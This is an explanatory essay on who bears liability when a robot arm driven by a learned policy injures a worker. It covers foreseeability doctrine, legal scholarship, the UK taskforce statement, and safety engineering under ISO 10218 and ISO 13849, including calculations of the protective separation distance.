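Developers can object that a neural network's errors are inherently unpredictable. Abungu replies that this unpredictability results from what he calls abstraction choices. Engineers specify a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leave out everything else. In an example he takes from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, an engineer designing a coffee machine treats water and beans as inputs and does not consider where they come from.

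Developers of large neural networks specify a mathematical goal and let training find the rules that achieve it. They could instead use written rules or a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow. They usually choose the network because it is more accurate or can do more, and they accept that nobody can fully explain its output. They also choose to make the system autonomous when they decide not to program every response. Abungu concludes that a developer should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability that it chose.

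He considers three replies. The first is that these systems are inherently opaque and prone to surprising behaviour. He finds this persuasive but incomplete, because developers still decide to build them and could reduce the problem by making different choices. The second is that AI companies spend heavily on making their models easier to interpret, which he regards as a late repair of a problem they created. The third is that everyone in the industry uses these methods, but courts have held that a common practice can still be careless.

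The argument suits industrial robots trained on curated data quite well, because the manufacturer could have used a programmed arm, or a learned vision system with separate planning software, and it decided which recordings to discard. But the argument is better at showing who should bear the risk than at showing that anyone could foresee the accident. A company that chooses an opaque system can foresee that the system will make some errors it cannot list in advance, but it can still be surprised by what the system does. The argument therefore still depends on a fairly broad description of the harm.

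More interpretable software would not necessarily have prevented the injury either. A decision tree trained on the same recordings would also have had no examples of hands to learn from. An engineer could inspect the tree and notice that it had no rule for hands, but could also find the gap by searching the training data.

Abungu's proposal has three parts:

- Courts should keep the existing rules where these already make foreseeability easy for the injured person to establish.
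- Where the duty stage is an obstacle, courts should replace detailed inquiries with a broad category. They should treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. In states that presume a duty, only extraordinary reasons, such as national security, should defeat it.
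- Juries should continue to examine the facts closely when they decide breach and proximate cause.

Under the proposal, an injured person would not have to trace the accident to a particular design choice. The proposal would not cover economic losses, partly because tort law has long protected people's bodies more than their money.

Abungu writes about AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no supervision, some of which can write their own code. A palletising policy that repeats one task is less autonomous, so his proposal would not clearly apply to it. The proposal might cover a robot that receives a general instruction and plans its own work. He also treats AI developers as the defendants, while a factory robot may involve a manufacturer, an integrator, an operator and a model supplier.

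The reform would probably also change fewer robot cases than software cases. A person beside an industrial arm is clearly at risk from it, so its manufacturer would have trouble denying that it owed that person a duty. A model supplier could more easily argue that it owed none. In most robot cases, the harder question is likely to be whether the company took enough care, and Abungu would leave that question to juries under the current rules.

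### Categories of harm

Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion without relying on abstraction choices. He argues that negligence requires the category of harm to be foreseeable, not the precise harm, and that AI errors are foreseeable. A business that deploys an AI system knows that it will sometimes be wrong and can usually tell what a wrong output would lead to, such as a missed diagnosis or a collision. Current systems perform limited tasks, so the range of harm is fairly easy to identify. He accepts that this may change if AI becomes so general that even the category of harm is unpredictable.

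This reasoning applies better to factory robots than to most software. Herbosch's examples include autonomous vehicles, which also injure people by moving. The ways an arm can hurt someone depend on its reach, speed, strength and load, which do not change when a neural network replaces a fixed program. A vision-language-action model can attempt thousands of tasks, but the arm it controls can still only hit, trap or cut someone, or drop or spill something, in the area around it. A humanoid that walks around a building can cause harm over a larger area, and a robot that handles chemicals adds other hazards, so the category of harm is easiest to define for a fixed arm.

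Foreseeing this type of accident does not settle what the company should have done about it. Herbosch sees two central duties for developers, to build a system reliable enough for its intended use and to explain its limits to the businesses that use it. He doesn't expect perfection, because at some point further training costs more than it is worth. A warning that the palletising arm's policy has never encountered people would give the operator important information, but it would probably not excuse the manufacturer if a cheap sensor could have prevented the injury.

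Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, also wants courts to focus on the general risk, according to Abungu. Weil would hold AI developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated that risk, even if the specific harm was a surprise. His suggestion concerns proximate cause, so it would help an injured person whose case has already passed the duty stage. He sees uncertainty in some areas, such as complex alignment failures and malicious misuse. A robot arm that hits a worker because its training data lacked people seems closer to the failures he considers relatively predictable.

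Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* offers a qualified defence of negligence for foundation models, which are large, multipurpose models trained on broad data. Ordinary negligence already covers any activity that poses a foreseeable risk of injury, and Ramakrishnan considers it the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Negligence is flexible enough to let courts deal with uses that more specialised rules would miss and consider the benefits a model brings to other people.

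Ramakrishnan argues that breach can be hard to prove because an injured person may have to pay for a long investigation into how a developer trained and tested its model, even when the model's behaviour was plainly wrong. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. In the case of the palletising arm, a worker could probably get to a jury by showing that the arm sped up towards a visible hand. A stronger version of the doctrine would require the company to prove that it had been careful.

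Liability can also discourage companies from looking for risks. A manufacturer that tests its arm with dummy hands creates evidence that it knew about a weakness. If it never tests, it can claim it did not expect the accident. Courts can partly correct for this by holding a company to what it should have known, but someone still has to show what a proper test would have found. This is one reason Ramakrishnan argues that advance regulation is necessary. Ramakrishnan also cites a California law that bars defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. A manufacturer could presumably still argue that it could not have foreseen the injury, so the dispute over how broadly to describe the accident would remain.

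### The English statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing English law might apply to unintended harm. The taskforce is a group of legal and technology experts supported by the UK Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. It published the final statement on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement takes largely the same position as the consultation draft (Mishcon de Reya, *AI and liability*, 2026) and is not binding on courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

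The taskforce concludes that English courts can adapt existing principles to AI case by case. Its distinction between developers of specialised and general-purpose systems is useful for robots. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary, gives the example of a developer of software that helps radiologists read scans. That developer may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. The taskforce thinks a foundation model developer is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of its model.

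The developer of a palletising policy is in a similar position to the developer of the scan-reading software. It knows the task and the setting and can expect errors, while a worker nearby cannot tell from the arm's smooth movements that the next one will be dangerous. The supplier of a general vision-language-action model has a better argument that it could not foresee every use, but that argument would be much weaker if it advertised the model for warehouses or helped adapt it to palletising.

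*Can AI be sued?*, by the law firm Bristows, covers the draft and reports that courts would consider data quality, development and testing, the design of guardrails, and whether anyone should have used AI for the task at all. An injured worker could therefore ask why the company discarded recordings with people in them and why it did not use a programmed arm behind a fence.

Lawyers differ somewhat on what the statement implies for more autonomous systems. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce acknowledges that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Both can be true, because when a system acts alone, there is no user's mistake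 to blame and attention shifts to the developer. It may also be harder to prove what the developer did wrong.

### Whether foreseeability still excludes anything

The main objection to the broad view is that almost any accident is foreseeable if described generally enough. Every machine can injure someone. If that is all a manufacturer needs to foresee, foreseeability no longer separates accidents it should have prevented from freak events, and negligence starts to resemble liability without fault.

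Supporters answer that a duty alone does not make the manufacturer liable. Suppose the manufacturer trained the arm on reach-ins, tested it with dummy hands and fitted a sensor to stop it, and the operator then disconnected the sensor without telling anyone. The injury is foreseeable in the broad sense, but the manufacturer may well have taken reasonable care. Or suppose the manufacturer carelessly left out the sensor, but the worker reached in so late that no sensor could have stopped the arm in time. The omission would then not have caused the injury. Or the arm might drop a box, and the noise might startle a forklift driver in the next aisle, who hits a shelf. A jury could decide that this accident was too remote from the danger of an arm striking people.

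This is a good answer to the fear of unlimited liability, but it makes foreseeability matter less, because most cases would then depend on which precautions were reasonable. That seems right for factory robots, where the dangers of a moving arm are well known and the disagreement is usually about how much a company should spend on reducing them. It also burdens companies that did take care, because they may have to defend themselves through a full trial. Abungu thinks juries treat both sides fairly at the later stages, but he bases this on the wording of the legal tests, not on a count of verdicts. Juries are supposed to judge what the company should have known before the accident, which is hard to do when an injured worker is in the courtroom.

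The Law Gazette reported the taskforce's warning that "liability gaps" may emerge when claimants have to prove what caused an autonomous system's decision. A worker may be unable to show that better data would have changed a particular movement. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce's answer is that English courts can draw inferences or view the claimant's evidence more generously when the defendant failed to keep relevant records. Simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails could also help. For example, engineers could rerun the palletising arm's last few seconds with a sensor in place, or with a policy trained on reach-ins, and see how often the arm still struck the hand.

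Together, Abungu's and Ramakrishnan's reforms would remove more of the limits than either would alone. If a court accepted a broad category of harm at the duty stage and also let a jury infer carelessness from a malfunction, the worker could reach trial by proving little more than that the arm struck a visible hand and caused the injury. The company would then need to persuade the jury that it had chosen its data, tests and safeguards carefully. It could still win with good records, but a company that had never tested the arm near people would have little evidence to offer.

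## The case that some failures cannot reasonably be foreseen

A manufacturer can choose its data carefully, test the arm with dummy hands and fit a sensor, and the arm may still injure someone in a way that surprises its engineers. Some legal scholars think robots trained on data will cause so many accidents of this kind that ordinary tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, will not be able to deal with them. They disagree about the remedy. If nobody could have foreseen the accident, making a careful manufacturer pay may seem unfair, but so may leaving the injured worker to bear the cost.

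### Complex robots in complex surroundings

Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, argues that companies that sell or use autonomous robots are unlikely to be held liable under either negligence or strict liability (liability without carelessness), because both depend on foreseeability. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019) summarise his reasoning in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, a complex robot interacts with surroundings that are just as hard to predict, and the effects do not simply add up, so neither the robot's actions nor the resulting harm is foreseeable in the sense the law requires.

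The experiments described earlier give this argument some support. Pairs of disturbances hurt one policy more than their separate effects would predict, so an engineer who had tested each disturbance alone would have been too optimistic. The number of combinations is also enormous. If ten things vary at the pallet, such as the box's size and angle, the light and the position of a worker's arm, and each can take ten noticeably different values, there are 10^10 combinations. At 1,920 cycles a day, the palletising arm would need more than 14,000 years to go through them all once.

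In an example from European tort scholarship, developers train a self-driving vehicle's software on many images of oncoming traffic, but none shows traffic against an extraordinarily bright sunset. If their test images have the same gap, the tests will not reveal it. Tests that do include such a sunset can still miss the problem if, say, all the oncoming vehicles in those images are lorries. The developers could then truthfully report that they had covered both low sun and oncoming traffic, and the software might still fail to recognise a car at sunset. A warehouse robot could similarly fail to recognise a worker's arm against evening sun coming through an open loading door.

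The failure may also be impossible to explain afterwards, because no single line of code is wrong. Rachum-Twaig (2020) concludes that current negligence and product liability law cannot deal adequately with AI-based robots whose actions may be "almost inherently unforeseeable".

This argument is much stronger for how an accident happens than for the kind of injury it causes, which Herbosch argues a business can usually foresee. Some commentators cited by Erdélyi and Erdélyi go further than Karnow's point about individual robots. They expect emergent behaviour, which arises from how a system's parts interact and not from any one part, to cause whole categories of harm that nobody could foresee. That is more plausible for a general-purpose robot than for a fixed arm. For example, a humanoid told to tidy a storeroom might pour two cleaning products into the same bucket and produce poisonous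 gas, which few engineers would list among the hazards of a walking machine.

### What people and developers can predict

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane bases her argument on psychology. People predict one another fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and much of their culture, and they tend to predict machines in the same way. She describes a network that seemed very good at recognising wolves in photographs until researchers found that it was responding to the snow in the background. Someone who had watched it label a hundred photographs correctly would have had no reason to expect it to miss a wolf indoors.

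A worker who has watched the palletising arm place thousands of boxes correctly may likewise expect it to notice a hand. Rane concludes that consumers and other ordinary people should not be responsible for foreseeing AI behaviour. That conclusion protects the worker, and it does not excuse the manufacturer, because she thinks developers can foresee a good deal:

- The same input can produce different outputs. Rane calls this inescapable, which is probably too strong, since engineers can often make software repeatable. But a robot's cameras rarely deliver exactly the same image twice anyway.
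- The system will reproduce patterns in its training data, including accidental ones such as the snow.
- People will overestimate how much the system understands.
- The system will sometimes do surprising and perhaps harmful things, even if nobody can list them beforehand.

She describes AI behaviour as "foreseeably unforeseeable". The paradox in her title is that developers could learn much more about how their systems fail, but have little incentive to look or to share what they find. She proposes making responsibility depend on what each party did with its knowledge of the system.

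Under Rane's principles, courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it for decisions with a significant possibility of harming someone. A company could rebut these presumptions with evidence, such as independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. Taken literally, the second presumption would cover almost every powerful robot arm that works near people. But Rane writes mainly about large, general models and says only that some of her principles apply to simpler ones. A robot policy that only stacks boxes is closer to the simpler kind.

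### Two opposite conclusions

The traditional view is that a careful manufacturer should not pay for an accident it could not have foreseen. Abungu rejects this defence for most injuries caused by autonomous agents, but explains the reasoning behind it, that holding people accountable for freak accidents nobody could have predicted would be unfair. Liability would also do little to make anyone more careful if no amount of care would have revealed the danger. When the manufacturer does not pay, the worker bears any cost that insurance or workers' compensation does not cover.

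Other scholars start from the same premise and conclude that liability should not depend on fault. According to Erdélyi and Erdélyi, the legal scholar David Vladeck would let courts infer liability from the bad outcome when nobody can establish fault. The courts would in effect run an insurance system that compensates blameless victims, and companies would spread the cost among their customers.

English law has a famous precedent in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s, which the UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) retells. Excavation for a reservoir to supply Rylands's cotton mill uncovered five blocked mineshafts. Nobody knew that they were poorly filled or that they connected with Fletcher's mine nearby. Water broke through twice, and Fletcher closed the mine and sued. He won, although Rylands had not known about the connection. Lord Blackburn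 stated the rule that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it at his peril.

Later courts narrowed the rule. The claimant must now show that the type of harm was foreseeable, though not the mechanism that caused it. This supports Karnow's claim that even strict liability depends on foreseeability, but a worker struck by a robot arm could easily meet the requirement. The bigger obstacle for a warehouse worker is that the rule now covers only isolated escapes from land, and an arm that hits someone beside the pallet has not escaped from the land. According to the blog, courts are unlikely to create a broader strict liability for AI agents that break out of a developer's test environment, because negligence can deal with most of the reported incidents.

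Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that some AI harms are unforeseeable but oppose extending strict liability to cover them. They argue that lawmakers designed the existing rules for other circumstances, that strict liability would punish innovation, and that it avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it. They propose a fund, at least partly paid for by the AI industry and modelled on guarantee schemes in the financial system, to quickly compensate people whose lawsuits would be hopeless, uncertain or too expensive. The fund would help injured workers, but it would give each manufacturer little reason to improve its own robots unless contributions rose with the number of accidents.

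### Manufacturer residual liability

*Liability for Robots* (2021), a working paper on the economics of accident law, sets out a rule that combines fault-based and strict liability. An operator or victim who was careless bears the loss. If neither was careless, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. The paper calls this rule manufacturer residual liability.

The rule is meant for what the paper calls design limitations, in which a robot meets a new circumstance and behaves badly. For example, a self-driving car might not know that a stretch of road is unusually slippery. Under ordinary product liability, a court would not treat the car's lack of this information as a defect, since no designer can account for every special circumstance. Malfunctions, such as software bugs, would remain under ordinary product liability.

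Suppose a box falls from the palletising arm one evening. The worker follows the operator's procedure, waits for the arm to move away and reaches in. Low sun behind the worker's sleeve causes the policy to swing the arm back early. The glare also blinds the safety sensor, which the manufacturer had chosen and tested properly. Although everyone took reasonable care, the worker's injury costs $100,000. The table shows who would bear this loss, and who would bear it if the operator or the worker had been careless.

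| Operator | Worker | Negligence alone | Manufacturer residual liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Worker bears $100,000 | Manufacturer pays $100,000 |
| Careless | Careful | Operator pays $100,000 | Operator pays $100,000 |
| Careful | Careless | Worker bears $100,000 | Worker bears $100,000 |
| Careless | Careless | Operator and worker share the loss | Operator and worker share the loss |

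The proposal changes the result only when both the operator and the worker were careful. The last row assumes a legal system that divides losses according to fault. Under other systems, the operator might pay everything or the worker might recover nothing. An employee can typically claim only workers' compensation from an employer, so the operator's share matters mainly for visitors and other people the operator doesn't employ.

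The economic argument for the rule concerns research. The paper writes the expected accident loss as

(w · z / r) · p(x, y) · L

Here w and z measure how much the operator and the potential victim engage in the activity, x and y measure how much care they take, p is the probability of an accident, L is its cost and r is the manufacturer's spending on research. Doubling r halves the expected loss. Suppose a manufacturer that spends $500,000 on research can expect $500,000 of accident losses across all its robots, for a total cost of $1 million. Spending $250,000 would raise the expected losses to $1 million and the total to $1.25 million. Spending $1 million would cut the expected losses to $250,000, but the total would again be $1.25 million. Society therefore does best when the manufacturer spends $500,000.

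A manufacturer that pays for these accidents has a reason to choose that level. Under negligence alone, it only has to do what a court would consider reasonable, and a court would struggle to judge how much research into unknown weaknesses is enough. A manufacturer that pays for these accidents would also add the expected payments to its prices. If one injury of this kind occurred for every 200 arms each year, it would add $500 per arm per year, while a competitor whose arms caused half as many of these injuries would add only $250.

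The rule's formula is a simplification, and nobody knows whether doubling research would halve accidents. The paper also assumes that a human operator can override the robot, but a shift supervisor could rarely do so in the fraction of a second before an arm strikes someone. It treats the manufacturer as a single company, so it doesn't divide the cost between a robot maker and a model supplier.

A more serious problem for factories is that many people who reach in front of a moving arm are in a hurry and have ignored an instruction. If a court found such a worker careless, the worker would bear the loss, although the manufacturer could easily have predicted the behaviour. The proposal therefore helps most in the unusual accidents where everyone followed the rules. It does little in more ordinary accidents, where an injured worker would still have to rely on ordinary negligence or product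 liability.

### Different rules for different uses

Abraham and Sharkey are less worried about opaque networks. In *Untangling AI Liability*, they argue that many claims depend on what happened, not on how the AI reached its decision. A jury can judge whether a company behaved reasonably, or whether a product's design was defective, without knowing why a network produced a particular output. For the palletising arm, the jury could consider whether a safer design was available without deciding whether the policy reacted to the sleeve or the sunlight.

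Abraham and Sharkey think the harder problem is choosing between one rule for all AI and several. Over centuries, the common law has moved from many specialised rules towards a more uniform standard of care. They believe AI calls for a move back towards variety, with negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation governing different uses and types of harm. They say it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat it all as a service, or to give it all immunity like the protection US law gives websites for content their users post.

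Product liability seems to suit a fixed arm sold for one task, because the manufacturer controls the design and knows the use. Negligence may suit a company that supplies a general model and has little control over where others install it. The case for strict liability is stronger for heavy robots that move among members of the public, who have not agreed to work near them and have had no training.

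If rules differed by use, companies would argue about which one applied. A supplier whose vision-language-action model ran both a warehouse arm and a delivery robot on the pavement might face different rules for the same error. That may be reasonable, because the people at risk differ, but it would make insurance harder to price. A single rule would be simpler, though it would probably be too strict for some uses or too lenient for others.

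### Known gaps and undiscovered ones

Karnow's premise needs a closer look when the manufacturer knows that its data has gaps. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, it emerged that the system did not account for jaywalking. Rane treats the precise cause as uncertain and contrasts two possibilities. The system may not have accounted for any jaywalkers, or its training data may have lacked a narrower group, such as jaywalkers with red hair. Any developer should expect jaywalking, but a failure limited to people with red hair would be much harder to anticipate.

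The palletising arm can have both kinds of gap. If its policy fails to avoid a hand 80% of the time, as assumed earlier, three trials with a dummy hand would have only a 0.8% chance of missing the problem. A manufacturer that ran no such trials could hardly call the failure unforeseeable, because even a few would almost certainly have revealed it.

Suppose a better-trained policy fails only when the sun is low behind the worker's sleeve, which happens in one reach-in out of 2,000. Even 500 trials under realistic, varied conditions would have about a 78% chance of missing the failure. A manufacturer that ran those trials has a good argument that it could not reasonably have known about this weakness. Some legal systems allow a similar argument in product liability, called the development-risk defence.

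How the manufacturer chose its tests also matters. If it took them from the same curated recordings as the training data, no hand would appear in either, and a perfect score would be no evidence of how the robot responds to hands. Rane wants courts to ask whether the test sample represented real use, whether an outsider had verified this, and whether the company had removed unpleasant examples, which mostly hides a policy's weaknesses.

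If a manufacturer ran no trials and the arm then injured a worker because of the sunlight, it could argue that testing would have made no difference, since even 500 trials would probably have missed the weakness. The worker would have a stronger case by arguing that the manufacturer should have taken another precaution, such as a lower speed or a sensor that still works in glare. A manufacturer that knows only that some gaps must exist still has a reason to take such precautions, just as the people who found the shafts under Rylands' reservoir had a reason to check the filling before letting the water in.

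The case for calling an accident unforeseeable is strongest when reasonable trials missed the weakness and reasonable general precautions also failed. Probably only a small share of accidents with fixed arms meet both conditions.

Even then, the failure may not remain unforeseeable for long. Among 100 such arms, with 5,800 reach-ins a year, the sunlight failure would occur about three times a year. If the worker's hand is in the arm's path in one in ten of those failures, contact would occur about every three and a half years. A manufacturer that collects reports from all its customers could learn about the sunlight from a near miss, before anyone is hurt, and would then find it hard to defend selling the next arm unchanged. The UK Human Rights Blog makes a similar point about AI agents, that publicity about the first escapes may make later ones foreseeable.

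## The case for protection that does not rely on the learned model

Machine-safety engineers assume that the palletising arm's policy may one day command any movement the motors can make, so they add a separate, simpler system that stops the arm before it hurts anyone. If that system works, nobody has to foresee rare conditions like the grey sleeve or the low sun to keep people safe.

In an early example from NIST, the US measurement and standards institute, laser scanners measure the position and speed of people "or any moving objects" around a robot (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012, *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*). The system calculates how much room the robot needs and stops it when something comes too close. It doesn't have to recognise a hand, and it works the same way whether a fixed program or a neural network is moving the arm.

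Engineers still have to foresee the hazard. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, defines a safety function in relation to "a specific hazardous event". Engineers must therefore write down an event such as "the moving arm strikes a person" before they can design a stop for it. This is much easier than predicting a network's mistakes, because a fixed arm can injure people in only a few ways.

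### Safer design, then guards, then warnings

Engineers reduce risk in a set order, which TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. They first make the machine itself less dangerous, then add guards and protective devices, and finally tell users about the remaining risks.

For the palletising arm, the first step could be a lighter arm, a lower top speed, or a conveyor with raised sides so that fewer boxes fall and fewer people reach in. The second step could be a fence with a gate that stops the arm, or a scanner. Warnings come last because they work only if people remember them, and a worker who sees a box fall may grab it without thinking.

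A policy trained to avoid hands is hard to place in this order. It looks like a safer design, but TR 5469 offers a method for using AI only in the second step. The cautious approach is to use this policy but still choose the guards as if it might ignore people.

### Performance levels

A safety function is usually a chain of parts. On the palletising arm, a scanner detects the person, a safety controller triggers a stop, and switches and brakes bring the arm to rest. The standard ISO 13849 grades the whole chain from a to e by its rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave it unable to do its job. The table also shows what each level means for this arm, which runs 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, or 4,800 hours a year.

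| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 2 years |
| b | 3 × 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 21 years |
| c | 10^-6 to 3 × 10^-6 | 69 years |
| d | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 208 years |
| e | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 2,083 years |

The failure rates of the parts add up. If the scanner, the controller and the brakes each fail dangerously 3 × 10^-7 times an hour, the chain fails 9 × 10^-7 times an hour and stays within level d. Adding a fourth part with the same rate would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^-6, which is only level c. Designers often use two channels that check each other, so no single fault disables the stop.

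The earlier estimate was 4.6 contacts a year if only the policy protected people. If a level d stop failed as often as the standard allows, and every failure went unnoticed until the arm hit someone, there would be one contact in about 208 years, nearly a thousand times fewer. A manufacturer running 100 such arms should still expect a failure about every two years, so regular checks of the scanner matter.

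These rates cover faults in the equipment, not a scanner that an integrator mounted in the wrong place or one that a shift supervisor unplugged because it kept stopping the line. Whether testing could ever show that a neural network meets level d is a separate question.

### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 applies to the robot and mainly concerns manufacturers, while Part 2 covers integrating the robot into a working installation. ISO replaced the 2011 editions of both parts in February 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new texts.

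Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. Class I robots have a moving structure of at most 10 kg, a maximum force of 50 N and a maximum speed of 250 mm/s, and their safety functions generally need only level b. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II, and its safety functions generally need level d. A warehouse palletising arm would almost certainly be Class II.

The level can also vary by function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of the ISO robotics committee, gives a default of level c for the emergency stop, which a person triggers with a button, and level d for the protective stop, which a device such as a scanner triggers. IBF Solutions describes the annex in Part 2 that lists these levels as informative and says designers may depart from it if they do a fuller risk assessment. Hartmann and colleagues describe the annex as normative,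 meaning binding. An integrator who wants to use a lower level should check the standard itself.

*Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) reports more than 20 safety functions in Part 1 of the new edition, compared with just a few in 2011. Nelson Shea has chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. Hartmann and colleagues list limits on stopping time and stopping distance among the additions. These limits are useful for learned robots because they restrict the arm's motion whatever the policy commands.

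The 2025 edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". Whether people can safely work beside a robot now depends on the whole application, including the gripper, the items it handles and the program it runs. Even a gentle arm may be unsafe to touch while it holds a sheet of cut metal. If a learned policy lets the arm pick up unfamiliar objects, the integrator has to consider everything it might pick up. Retraining the policy presumably changes the application too. The list of tasks that a risk assessment must consider has grown from 10 to 22 and now includes changes to the application and software integration.

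The changes that Hartmann and colleagues describe include no special rules for learned policies. To the engineers, this is reasonable because the protection is supposed to work with any policy. The European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, which gives them legal weight there. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

### Sharing space with people

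Nelson Shea lists safety scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions as alternatives to a fence. The 2025 standard describes three main ways for people and robots to share space:

- Under hand-guided control, a person moves the robot by holding a control on it.
- Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but too gently to injure them.
- Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down or stops before anyone can touch it while it is moving dangerously.

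The limits used in power and force limiting depend on the type of contact. In the standard's terms, contact is quasi-static if the arm pins a hand against the pallet so that it cannot escape, and transient if the arm bumps a shoulder that can move away. Part 2 gives force and pressure limits for both types across 29 regions of the body. Force limits matter most for broad surfaces, and pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. Integrators have to measure the contact to check that it stays within the limits.

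Slowing the arm helps a great deal because its kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. At 0.25 m/s, it carries one-sixteenth of the energy it has at 1 m/s. The shape of the load also matters. An arm pressing with 100 N exerts 10 N per square centimetre through a flat surface of 10 square centimetres, but 100 N per square centimetre through a box corner of one square centimetre.

This is awkward for an arm controlled by a learned model, which may pick up something that nobody measured. The integrator would have to set the force and speed for the sharpest and heaviest item the arm could lift, or use a separate device to keep unsuitable items away from it. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation will often remain the better choice for faster work.

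### Calculating the separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance at which the robot can still stop before it hits someone, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines it. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification that the 2025 standard has largely absorbed:

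S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. S_r is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C allows for how far a hand or arm can intrude before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the palletising arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, travelling 0.15 m as it does. The last three terms add up to 0.20 m.

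S_h = 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m

S_r = 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m

S_p = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

The arm must therefore begin its stop while the person is at least 1.09 m away. More than half of that distance comes from the person's movement.

The formula does not include the policy or its training data. The reaction time is that of the scanner and the safety controller, which do not depend on the network's output. If the arm relied on the policy to stop, and the policy worked from images up to 0.8 seconds old, the same calculation would give a distance of 1.76 + 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 2.91 m, and that distance would be sufficient only if the policy then responded correctly.

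But the result depends on the arm's speed, which the policy sets unless something limits it. The next table assumes the arm always brakes equally hard.

| Robot speed | Stopping time | Braking distance | Separation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.01 m | 0.51 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.60 m | 2.12 m |

An integrator might watch the policy for a week, find that it never exceeds 1 m/s and set the scanner to 1.09 m. If an unfamiliar image later made the policy command 2 m/s, that distance would be about half what it should be. The integrator needs a safety function that enforces the speed limit, so that the speed used to calculate the distance remains valid whatever the policy does.

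The person's speed also has to be assumed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) describes an experiment in a small workspace where the researchers assumed that people would approach at no more than 0.8 m/s. For the palletising arm, that assumption would shrink the distance to 0.77 m. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s would cover 0.64 m before the arm stopped, and the arm would cover another 0.25 m, so the two could collide.

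A scanner that watches a horizontal plane near the floor detects legs, so a worker can lean over the plane's edge and reach in undetected. Suppose the 0.20 m consists of 0.08 m for C and 0.12 m for measurement errors. If a worker could extend an arm 0.85 m past the edge before the scanner detected anything, C would rise to 0.85 m and the separation distance to 1.86 m. The integrator therefore has to anticipate that people will lean in, which is easy, and measure how far they can reach from each side.

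### The cost of cautious stopping

These distances make robots stop often. An arm can't run at 1 m/s while the worker who wraps finished pallets stands 1 m away. Many installations therefore use two zones. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells where the robot slows steadily as someone crosses an outer warning field and stops when they enter an inner protective field. If the warning field extended from 1.09 m to 2.09 m, the arm would run at half speed with a person at 1.59 m.

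The same researchers propose tracking people with cameras, mapping where they usually stand and walk, and using the map to suggest new fields. This could save time without reducing safety if the map only helps to choose a better layout and every field still meets the required distance. But if an integrator shrank a field because hardly anyone walked there, a person who walked there once a year would lose protection. The records of where people walk would miss rare events, just as the robot's curated data does.

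Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame unnecessary stops on conservative assumptions, such as treating a person's velocity as constant. They use measurements of the person's acceleration to predict how close the person will come during a worst-case stop. A control barrier function, which is a mathematical constraint, then adjusts the robot's commands to maintain the required separation. Their second version, which adjusts speed and limits how far the arm leaves its path, had 63% less average path error than their first. They tested both versions in simulation and on a real arm.

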